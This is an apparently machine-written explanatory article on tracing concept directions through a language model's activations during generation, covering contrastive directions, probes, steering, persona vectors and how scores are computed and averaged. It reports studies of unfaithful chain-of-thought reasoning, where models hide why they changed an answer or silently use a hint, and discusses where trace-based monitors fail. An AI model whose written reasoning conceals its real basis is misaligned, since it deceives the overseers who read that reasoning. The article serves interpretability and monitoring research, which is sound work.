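# Tracing a concept direction through a language model's activations during generation

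## Activations, directions and the idea of a concept trace

To produce each word, a large language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some concepts, such as honesty or the sentiment of a film review, line up with particular directions in the space of those numbers. Once they have found the direction for a concept, they can score the activations against it at successive points as the model writes. This series of scores is a concept trace. It can be plotted as a curve and estimates how strongly the model represents the concept at each point.

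Concept traces matter most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People read the reasoning to check the answer, but it may have played little part in producing that answer. A concept trace is measured from the model's activations, so it might provide evidence that people can't get from reading the text.

### How a model generates text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, an update from the layer's attention part, and an update from its feed-forward part. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value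 at one layer for one token is an activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a passage of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers.

In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward part applies the same function to each token separately. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that information moves only forward along the text, so an activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token is therefore the only one with access to all the text so far. The model makes its prediction from that token, using a final matrix to convert its top-layer activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

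Generating a long text means doing this over and over. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the loop: the model takes a sequence, produces one token, appends it, and starts again on the longer sequence. They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. (Real systems keep a cache of intermediate results to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens.)

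A language model can compute something without stating it in the text it generates. Attention lets later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. If the model has already arrived at an answer by the end of the question, that answer can remain available at every later token, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

The loop also complicates any trace, because the activation at token 300 depends on tokens 1 to 300, including those the model wrote. Once a model has written "this request looks dangerous", that sentence is part of the input for every later token, and a rise in a danger score may reflect little more than the presence of those words.

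### Directions and projection

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's prominence partly to a 2013 finding that subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". Adding a single male-to-female vector to "king" would then give approximately "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this finding. Elhage and colleagues (2022) formulate it as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

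We measure a concept in an activation by projecting the activation onto the concept direction. For example, we can draw an activation with only two numbers, (3, 4), as an arrow from the origin. If the concept direction is an arrow of length 1 along the horizontal axis, a perpendicular from the tip of the activation meets that axis at 3, which is the projection. The 4 is the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction, so it does not affect the projection. With 4,096 numbers the calculation is the same. We multiply the matching entries of the activation and the direction, then add up the products (the dot product).

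A common variant, cosine similarity, also divides by the length of the activation. Here the length is 5, so the cosine is 0.6. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the projection but leaves the cosine unchanged.

An activation has projections onto many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that lies far along directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and possibly along one for the Matterhorn. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by treating an activation as the sum of the vectors for all the concepts it encodes. Under that assumption, the projection onto a danger direction equals the contribution of danger itself plus the components of the other concept vectors along that direction. Vectors perpendicular to the direction contribute nothing.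 Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are close to perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, so unrelated concepts should add little to the projection. Related concepts can still add to it. If the vector for violence has a positive component along the danger direction, a description of a medieval battle will raise the danger score.

A trace requires less than the full sum. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the requirement as a monotonic relation, where the projection should increase as the property becomes more present in the input.

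Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in at least two models. The weak version is hard to refute but uninformative, because success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another concept or model. According to the survey, a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

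A flat trace may mean that the researcher has defined the concept differently from how the model represents it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to tell black pieces from white ones in its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, which showed that the model represented the board linearly in those terms.

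The mathematical results that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the final layer, just before the model picks a token, but concept traces usually come from middle layers. For those layers, the support is empirical and has to be established separately for each concept.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. A linear probe also yields a direction. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) explains that training a linear probe finds a boundary between activations with the concept and activations without it, and that the direction perpendicular to this boundary best separates them.

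Hazenoot and colleagues used probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters. On 500 test sentences for the environmental category, a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% when the same model was asked a yes-or-no question about each sentence. Activations can evidently hold usable information that the model's answers leave out.

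AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It doesn't require a cut-off. On the environmental sentences, the Llama probe reached 0.985, but a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.954 on the same data. A score can therefore have a high AUROC even if it responds mostly to vocabulary.

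The meaning of a probe's label matters as much as the probe's accuracy. An outcome probe's label is the model's own eventual answer or action. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a poison works. A concept direction for danger might give a high score throughout, while an outcome probe for refusal correctly predicts that the model will answer. Both results can be correct because the concept direction measures danger, not whether the model will refuse.

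Steering uses a direction to change the model instead of measuring it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations during generation and observes how the output changes. In *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), adding an honesty direction made a model tell the truth when it would otherwise have lied. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. A model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain now said that the world's highest mountain was in the United States.

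### Load-bearing and decorative reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, reports that chain of thought brings large gains on mathematics and symbolic logic but small or even negative ones on most other tasks. The model's architecture suggests why it can help. A single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of sequential computation. Each extra token adds another pass, and all later passes can use what the model has already written.

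None of this guarantees that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it is the reasoning that led to the answer. Pan and colleagues summarise several experiments in which models' written reasoning was unfaithful. In one, models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options of a multiple-choice question, then wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the reordering. In another, researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and models often invented a derivation of it without acknowledging the hint.

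Calling reasoning text "faithful" can mean that the model depends on it or that it accurately describes what the model did. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs every earlier number to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain how the program computed it. Similarly, a model may depend heavily on its reasoning text even though the text is a poor account of what the model did.

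Reasoning text is load-bearing if changing it changes the answer, and decorative otherwise. This distinction is narrower than faithfulness and easier to test, but some cases are hard to classify. Pan and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved complex problems using meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, in place of reasoning. If a model uses its reasoning text this way, the answer depends on the extra forward passes rather than the wording, so rewriting the text would not change the answer, but deleting it might.

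An answer can also depend only partly on the chain of thought. In a 2024 study of Llama-2, which the survey also covers, Dutta and colleagues found that the model worked toward an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and that the two routes converged in later layers. When both routes lead to the same answer, the text doesn't show which one the answer depended on.

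### From lie detection to reasoning steps

Researchers were training linear probes on the intermediate layers of neural networks by 2017. Zou and colleagues later introduced a running trace as part of a wider programme they named representation engineering. They had a model process the same statements under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, extracted a direction from the differences in its activations, and scored each token of new responses against it. Steering with contrastive vectors developed during the same period. Turner and colleagues had already proposed adding the difference between two activations, and Rimsky and colleagues applied a related method to Llama 2 in work published in 2024. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) traced reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Their procedure, Concept Walk, averages the activations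 within each step of a chain of thought and compares the average with a safety direction. They also ran it on reasoning that they had deliberately altered.

The early lie detector showed both why such curves are useful and why they are hard to interpret. In one test, the model played a student with a D- who had thrown out the teacher's gradebook and now had to report a grade. When told that it had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the dishonesty score rose, as one would hope. But in the version where the student told the truth, the detector also flagged the words "say that I did better" in a sentence about resisting the temptation to lie. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless output, and Zou and colleagues concede that it may not reliably track intent. A trace can locate where in a text a concept becomes active, but it does not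 by itself establish whether the model is discussing the concept, acting on it or merely processing a word associated with it.

Zou and colleagues state that reading activations provides evidence only of correlation, so it can't establish whether the activity affects the model's behaviour. Their comparison of methods for finding a direction for utility (how desirable a situation is) supports this. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, classified situations most accurately, but pushing the activations along it hardly changed the model's behaviour.

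They recommend three further tests: stimulate or suppress the direction, remove it and see whether performance drops, and restore it after removal to see whether performance recovers. These interventions on activations test what the direction does, but they don't settle whether the written reasoning matters. Suppose a danger trace climbs steadily through a chain of thought and the model then refuses the request. The reasoning may have caused both the climb and the refusal, or the question may have fixed the refusal before the first step, with the trace climbing only because the model was writing about danger. Steering might show that the danger direction can produce refusals, but that result would fit both explanations. Telling them apart requires keeping the question fixed, changing the reasoning text, and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

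## Learning a concept direction from contrastive examples

The scores in a concept trace depend on the direction, which depends on the examples a researcher used to learn it. If the examples of danger are all long and the harmless ones are all short, the direction will partly represent length. The arithmetic is simple, so the main difficulty is choosing the examples.

### From matched pairs to a vector

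The simplest procedure is difference of means. The researcher starts by writing pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For a danger direction, one pair might be "Write a note thanking my neighbour" and "Write a note threatening my neighbour". The researcher then runs the model on every text and records the activation at one layer and one token, often the last. Averaging the activations on the positive texts gives μ₊, and averaging those on the negative texts gives μ₋. The direction is the difference between them:

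v = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing v by its own length leaves a vector of length 1, ready for projection:

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Suppose activations had only three numbers. Two positive texts give (3, 5, 2) and (5, 5, 2), and two negative texts give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2). The averages are (4, 5, 2) and (1, 1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, 4, 0). The third entry of v is 0 because the third number is 2 in every text. The length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting the four texts onto v̂ gives 5.8 and 7.0 for the positives and 0.8 and 2.0 for the negatives.

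With matched pairs, subtracting the averages gives the same vector as averaging the differences. Both toy pairs differ by exactly (3, 4, 0). In real pairs, the difference varies because each text also has its own subject and wording, but variations in scattered directions tend to cancel in the average. The directions in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) come from about 50 pairs per behaviour. Each pair uses one prompt in a single shared template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed.

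### How confounds enter the direction

Averaging doesn't remove a difference that runs the same way in every pair, however many pairs there are. Suppose the third number in the toy example rises with the length of the text, and the researcher has written longer positive texts, so it is 14 for both positives and still 2 for both negatives. Now v = (3, 4, 12), its magnitude is 13, and v̂ is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), which mostly reflects text length. A long harmless text at (1, 1, 14) scores 13.5, while a short dangerous one at (4, 5, 2) scores only 4.3. If half the texts in each set were long, the third number would have the same average in both sets and would cancel.

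Topic can distort a direction in the same way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The researchers built one set of examples with the natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. On the skewed set, a direction computed from mean activations had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 on the set with the natural mix. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, but this required topic labels, and a researcher who hasn't noticed a confound won't have labels for it.

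Grouping examples by whether the model answered correctly can also introduce a confound. Suppose a researcher looks for a direction for sound logical inference by contrasting problems the model solved with problems it got wrong. If the correct answer to nearly all the failed problems is "contradiction", the resulting direction mostly separates "entailment" from "contradiction". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this the label-outcome confound and suggests balancing the successes and failures by class. Switching to principal components didn't help, as steering with the new vector lowered accuracy on entailment problems to 44.2%.

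In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), steering with a contrastive direction for social bias made a model choose the "unknown" option about 7 percentage points more often. The direction was almost perpendicular to one designed to change the model's preferences between answers, with an average cosine of −0.016. Someone who looked only at a bias score might have mistaken the extra "unknown" answers for a reduction in bias.

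Even a clean contrast defines the concept only relative to the negative examples. In one task from *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), the positive prompts ask for a solution in C++ and the negative prompts ask for one in Python. The resulting direction represents C++ as opposed to Python, and the examples don't determine how it should score a request for Rust.

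Prompt format also affects the learned direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares directions learned from the same datasets with different prompt formats, such as with or without worked examples. The cosine similarity between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with another. Directions with similar steering effects can therefore point in quite different ways, and so could produce different traces of the same text.

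### Alternatives to difference of means

v̂ is the unit vector that maximises the gap between the two groups' average scores. Other methods optimise other quantities and give different directions, even on the toy data.

| Method | What it optimises | Direction on the toy data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | The gap between the groups' average scores | (0.60, 0.80, 0) |
| Logistic regression | The predicted probability of the correct labels | (0.24, 0.97, 0) with almost no regularisation |
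| First principal component | The variance of all the scores, ignoring the labels | (0.66, 0.75, 0) |
| Recursive feature machine | The accuracy of a nonlinear predictor, from which it then extracts a direction | Depends on the settings |

Logistic regression gives more weight to the second number because it is 5 in every positive text and 1 in every negative one, while the first number varies within each group. With almost no regularisation (the penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small), logistic regression approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the closest positive and negative examples. Here those are (3, 5, 2) and (2, 1, 2), which differ by (1, 4, 0).

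Principal component analysis works on the toy data because the concept accounts for most of the variation. If the third number took the values 2 and 22 within each group, the first principal component would mostly follow that number, while the difference of means would not change. Zou and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the principal component of differences between activations. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since a vector and its negative describe the same line. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) picks the sign for which the scores correlate positively with the labels.

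Recursive feature machines, which *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies to language models, can use patterns that no weighted sum of the activation's entries would capture. The algorithm fits a nonlinear predictor of the label and computes its gradient g at each example, which is the change to the activation that would raise the prediction fastest. It then averages the products of each gradient with itself:

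M = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

The top eigenvector of M is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive. The algorithm uses M to stretch the activation space along the sensitive directions, refits the predictor and repeats. The output is still one direction, so a new activation is scored as before, by taking its dot product with that direction.

The choice of method matters more when the two groups of examples overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that logistic regression and difference of means gave almost the same direction for compassion, with average cosine similarities of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosine similarity was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. When the groups overlap, logistic regression rotates its boundary to reduce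 errors, which moves its direction away from the line between the group averages.

The best classifier may even put weight on activation entries that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose one entry is the concept plus some noise, and another is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise, so a good classifier learns something like (1, −1). The concept changes only the first entry, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect.

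Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters with a family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v, rescaled to length 1

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w points almost along the difference of means. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to directions in which the examples of each group spread widely. In the toy example, λ = 1 gives w = (0.35, 0.94, 0).

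Sadeghi and Becker measured how well directions in this family detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best detectors did. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a steering effect 27 to 56% stronger than the difference of means, but the gain shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for the two measurements.

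Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found a similar gap across 50 concepts and four models. They restricted linear probes to the directions in activation space that most affect the model's output. The median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes evidently used information that helped predict the label but had little influence on what the model wrote.

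No method works best everywhere. When Hsu and colleagues steered four models on 11 tasks at a fixed strength, difference of means had the highest average success in two models and logistic regression in the other two. The gap between the best and worst methods was under 4 points in three models and about 8 in the smallest.

Difference of means can be a better choice for tracing than the best detector, even though tracing only involves reading activations. A detector that cancels noise works only as long as the noise in new text behaves as it did in the examples, and a long chain of thought may look very different from a set of short prompts. Difference of means does not rely on that similarity. It also tends to steer better, so a researcher can use one direction both to draw the trace and to test what the direction does.

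### Choosing the layer and the token

The same examples give a different direction at every layer and token position, so the researcher has to choose among them. One approach is to compare how well each direction separates examples that weren't used to learn it. The exact layer may not matter much. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a layer about 44% of the way through each model. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best in every model.

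However, high accuracy at the best layer is weak evidence that a direction is special. Hsu and colleagues used directions learned by recursive feature machines to detect concepts in 11 tasks, and compared them with random directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the learned directions classified 96% of prompts correctly when averaged over all layers, and the random ones 66%. At the best layer for each task, the figures were 99% and 92%. A researcher who picks the best layer for a learned direction therefore needs to compare it with random directions at their own best layers.

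The alternative is to choose by what happens when the researcher removes the direction from the activations or adds it to them. Li and colleagues followed a procedure that Arditi and colleagues had developed for refusal. They computed a candidate at each layer and at each token position after the user's instruction, and kept the one whose removal did most to stop the model refusing harmful prompts. The winner also had to meet three conditions:

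- Adding it on harmless prompts had to induce refusal.
- Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) below 0.1.
- It could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may simply suppress particular output words.

This procedure guarantees that the direction has some causal influence, but it also ties the direction to the behaviour used in the test. Li and colleagues learned candidate directions from safe and unsafe prompts, then selected among them by how well they controlled refusal. They acknowledge that the result may partly encode refusal patterns. The procedure would have rejected a candidate that tracked danger more accurately but did not affect refusal.

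Which token's activation to use depends on what the researcher wants it to reflect. At the last token of a prompt, the model has processed the whole request and is about to respond. Sadeghi and Becker found that using this one token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the maximum over all the tokens. An average over the tokens of a response reflects the model's processing while it writes. Since a trace scores tokens that the model has generated, examples of generated text match this use more closely.

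### Persona vectors

A character trait is hard to capture in a pair of texts because it concerns how the model behaves, not what it reads about. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that avoids this problem by having the model produce both sides of the contrast in its own responses. Given the name of a trait, such as evil, and a plain-language description, the pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours and records the model's activations while it responds. The persona vector is the difference between the activations on responses that show the trait and on those that don't. The study mainly covers evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

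*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reuses the prompt-generation part of this pipeline for 240 traits. For each trait, a frontier model wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The researchers generated 2,400 responses with each kind of prompt and scored them from 0 (trait not expressed) to 100 (strongly expressed). They kept a trait only if enough of its prompt pairs produced scores at least 50 points apart. For each trait they kept, they averaged the activations over all response tokens and subtracted the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the encouraging prompts.

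The responses need to be scored because a system prompt doesn't guarantee the behaviour. A model told to be evil may refuse, and if refusals end up among the positive examples, they shift the vector toward refusal. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, warns that the judge may have systematic preferences about how a trait should be expressed. If it gives high scores only to theatrical villainy, a vector built from its choices will measure that style rather than evil in general.

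Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. In *PERSONA* (2026), prompts from a model with about a billion parameters were used to produce vectors for LLaMA-3-8B, which scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark with the vectors applied and 8.39 when simply prompted for the trait.

Anthropic tested its vectors by steering models with them. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information. Anthropic also used the vectors to select training data from a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on the samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. Some of those samples hadn't looked like a problem to people or to a language-model judge, so the vector detected more than obvious flattery.

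The result most relevant to traces is that high projections onto a trait's persona vector, measured before the model responded, correlated with responses that showed the trait. Anthropic's researchers tested this by combining user questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it.

A correlation like this can come from differences between system prompts or from differences between conversations that share one. Suppose every encouraging system prompt gives a projection near 10 and produces evil responses, while every discouraging one gives a projection near 0 and produces kind responses. The overall correlation would be close to perfect. But among conversations with the same system prompt, the projection might not predict which questions will get an evil response. In that case the vector would be registering the instruction, which is already visible in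 the prompt.

The same caution applies to *Neural Transparency* (2025), which used a model to write system prompts at five levels of each trait and found that persona scores rose linearly with the level. This is good evidence that the projection varies with the strength of the trait, but it also compares different instructions. A trace follows a single conversation, usually under one system prompt, so the correlation within one type of prompt better indicates how informative changes in the trace will be.

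### Concept directions and outcome probes

The same arithmetic can produce an outcome probe if the labels come from what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker built one from 4,000 factual questions. They sampled six answers to each question from the model and labelled the question by whether at least one was correct. They then learned a direction that separated the two groups of questions, using the activation at the last prompt token, before the model began to answer. Another model would get different questions right, so the same questions would have different labels. For their truthfulness direction, they used answers already labelled true or false, and those labels don't depend on the model.

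This is why a danger direction and a refusal probe can give different readings of the novelist's question about poison and both be right. The refusal probe can use anything that predicts refusal, including the topic, the wording of the system prompt, or an answer the model has already settled on. Its accuracy doesn't show which of these it used. Sadeghi and Becker make a similar distinction about their own labels, which record whether a correct answer appeared in six attempts, not whether the model knows the fact.

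Persona vectors share features with both. The examples are the model's own responses, sorted by how it behaved, but the activations come from when the behaviour was already under way. Using such a vector to predict a response that hasn't started therefore needs separate evidence.

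## Computing the trace during generation

Once a researcher has a direction, computing the trace takes only a few extra lines of code:

1. Each time the model processes a token, copy the activation h at the layer where the researcher learned the direction.
2. Compare h with the unit direction v̂ and store the score.
3. When the model has finished, combine the scores into a curve, for example by averaging over each reasoning step.

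When the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, comparing it with the concept direction takes 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the billions the model already performs. Choosing the score and deciding how to combine scores across tokens and texts is harder, because the same activations can give quite different curves depending on these choices.

It is easy to misread the timing of a score by one token. The model computes the activation at token 50 after choosing token 50, and uses it to choose token 51. If a danger score jumps at the word "explosive", the jump comes from the model processing a word it has just written. The activation from which the model chose that word is one token earlier. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) includes both activations for every generated token by starting each series at the last prompt token, from which the model chooses its first token,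 and then adding one activation per generated token.

### Recording live or re-running stored text

A researcher can save activations while the model generates, or save only the tokens and run the model over them again later. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses the second method. An activation can't depend on later tokens, so a single pass over the prompt and the finished text reproduces the activations from generation, apart from small rounding differences.

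Re-running the model on the finished text is usually more convenient than recording live, because the model processes all the tokens at once and the researcher can try another layer or direction on the same text. It also works for text that the model didn't write. Li and colleagues used it to score the flawed reasoning steps they had inserted. Live recording is necessary for acting on the score during generation, for instance by stopping a response once a danger score crosses a threshold.

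The second pass has to use the same tokens as the original generation, including the formatting around the prompt, because converting tokens to text and back can split words differently. If the researcher steered the model during generation, the second pass has to apply the same steering.

The trace also has to be computed with the same model that generated the text. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. At each generated token, they measured whether captions of similar-looking images had similar activations. This alignment moved through recognisable phases as the model wrote a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled what it could about the subject and then described the scene. When a different model, OLMo3-7B-Think, processed Qwen's text, the phases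 disappeared. Running a closed model's reasoning text through an open model therefore can't recover the closed model's trace.

### Raw projection, centred projection and cosine

The simplest score is the raw projection:

h · v̂

Its zero has no particular meaning, because even harmless text may have a large positive projection. The centred projection fixes this by subtracting the projection of the point halfway between the two group averages:

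h · v̂ − m, where m = ½(μ₊ + μ₋) · v̂

A positive score now means that the activation is closer, along the direction, to the average positive example than to the average negative one. The formula for the cosine is:

(h · v̂) / ‖h‖

The toy danger direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) shows how they differ. The averages of its positive and negative examples project to 6.4 and 1.4, so m is 3.9. Suppose a model's reasoning has three steps with the following activations:

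| Activation at the step | Raw projection | Centred projection | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.4 | −2.5 | 0.57 |
| (4, 5, 2) | 6.4 | +2.5 | 0.95 |
| (4, 5, 20) | 6.4 | +2.5 | 0.30 |

Between the second and third steps, only the third number changes, which has zero weight in the direction. Both projections stay the same, but the cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.30 because the activation has become about three times as long. The third step therefore has a lower cosine than the harmless first step. Someone who plotted only the cosine would conclude that the danger signal had appeared and then disappeared.

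Something similar can happen in real models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier findings that single entries of an activation can reach the thousands, and that a few such entries can dominate cosine similarity. They can still affect the raw projection, because a learned direction rarely gives any entry a weight of exactly zero. For example, an entry of 2,000 with a weight of 0.01 adds 20 to the projection.

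The table also shows that a cosine of zero is not a meaningful baseline. The first step equals the average of the harmless examples, yet its cosine is 0.57. Cosines measure angles from the origin, and real activations tend to cluster some way from it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the centre of GPT-2's average token representations moved from 35 to 379 away from the origin across the layers. At the last layer, a typical representation was only about 0.3 times as far from the centre as the centre was from the origin, so the representations all lay in roughly the same direction from the origin. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) calls this the "galaxy-far-away effect" and recommends subtracting the mean activation before taking cosines.

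In the toy example, subtracting the midpoint (2.5, 3, 2) from each activation before computing the cosines gives −1, +1 and 0.14. This centring gives the cosine a sensible zero, so the signs are now right. The third step still scores far below the second because the cosine remains sensitive to unrelated components.

Centring can also discard useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of 169 demographic profiles with survey data. Subtracting the shared mean raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within the narrower groups of profiles the study focused on, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

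The cosine may still be closer to what the rest of the model can use if activations differ in length from token to token for reasons unrelated to the concept. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so doubling an entire activation barely changes what the next layer computes.

Li and colleagues used an uncentred cosine. They mainly compare traces of original and altered reasoning, so an offset shared by both has little effect on the comparison. A single curve's height is harder to interpret, and a drop could come from an increase in the activations' norm. Plotting the centred projection and the norm alongside the cosine would show whether it did.

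A centred score of zero is the midpoint computed from the contrastive examples. The activations in a long chain of thought may all be shifted relative to those examples, so zero isn't a universal boundary between danger and safety.

### Averaging and running maxima

Scores for single tokens are noisy, partly because they depend on individual words. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) grouped the mid-layer activations of GPT-OSS-20B while the model solved mathematics problems. When the groups were based on raw activations, the assigned group changed at seemingly arbitrary tokens and mostly reflected vocabulary rather than the stage of the solution.

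Averaging over a reasoning step reduces this noise. If a step has n tokens, its activation is

h_step = (1/n) Σ h_t

and the researcher scores the average. With the raw projection, the order of operations doesn't matter, because the projection of an average equals the average of the projections. With the cosine it does matter. Suppose a step has two tokens, with activations (4, 5, 2) and (4, 5, 20). Averaging their cosines gives 0.63, but the cosine of their average is 0.50, because the longer activation counts for more. Steps also differ in how many tokens they contain, so a sharp movement at a five-word step deserves less trust than the same movement at a long paragraph.

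A researcher who wants a value at every token can use a running mean, which averages everything so far, or a cumulative maximum, which keeps the highest score so far. Suppose four tokens score 1.4, 6.4, 1.4 and 1.4:

| Token | Score | Running mean | Cumulative maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6.4 |

The cumulative maximum of a single score never falls, so it suits a monitor that has to catch one dangerous sentence in a long text, but it can't show a model moving away from a dangerous idea. The running mean can fall, but it responds more and more slowly because the tenth token has a weight of one tenth and the thousandth only one thousandth. It can therefore level off late in a chain of thought even if the scores are still changing. An average over only the last 20 tokens stays equally sensitive throughout,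 but it lags about 10 tokens behind the text.

Some evidence suggests that averaging over generated text does more than cancel noise, and that different tokens hold different parts of the content. In the caption experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the average over all generated tokens matched the images better than any single token did. To test whether averaging helped only by cancelling noise, they added random noise to the averages. This lowered alignment when each caption was paired with its own image, but not when the pairs were shuffled.

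Averaging over prompt tokens, however, did no better than using the best single tokens near the end of the prompt, perhaps because early tokens have no access to later ones. This is a reason to start an average at the first generated token. But Wang and colleagues measured how whole texts relate to one another, and an average over 128 tokens can represent a scene well without showing when any part of it appeared.

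### Probe trajectories in seven reasoning models

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied probes throughout the chains of thought of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used the probes to predict whether the final response would be harmful or, on mathematics problems, incorrect. They call the resulting curve a probe trajectory.

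The single-token readings were unstable, moving by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. In predicting harmful responses, a probe that used only the latest token had an average AUROC of 72.0%. A probe on the running mean of the activations reached 91.3%, and one that used cumulative maxima reached 92.5%.

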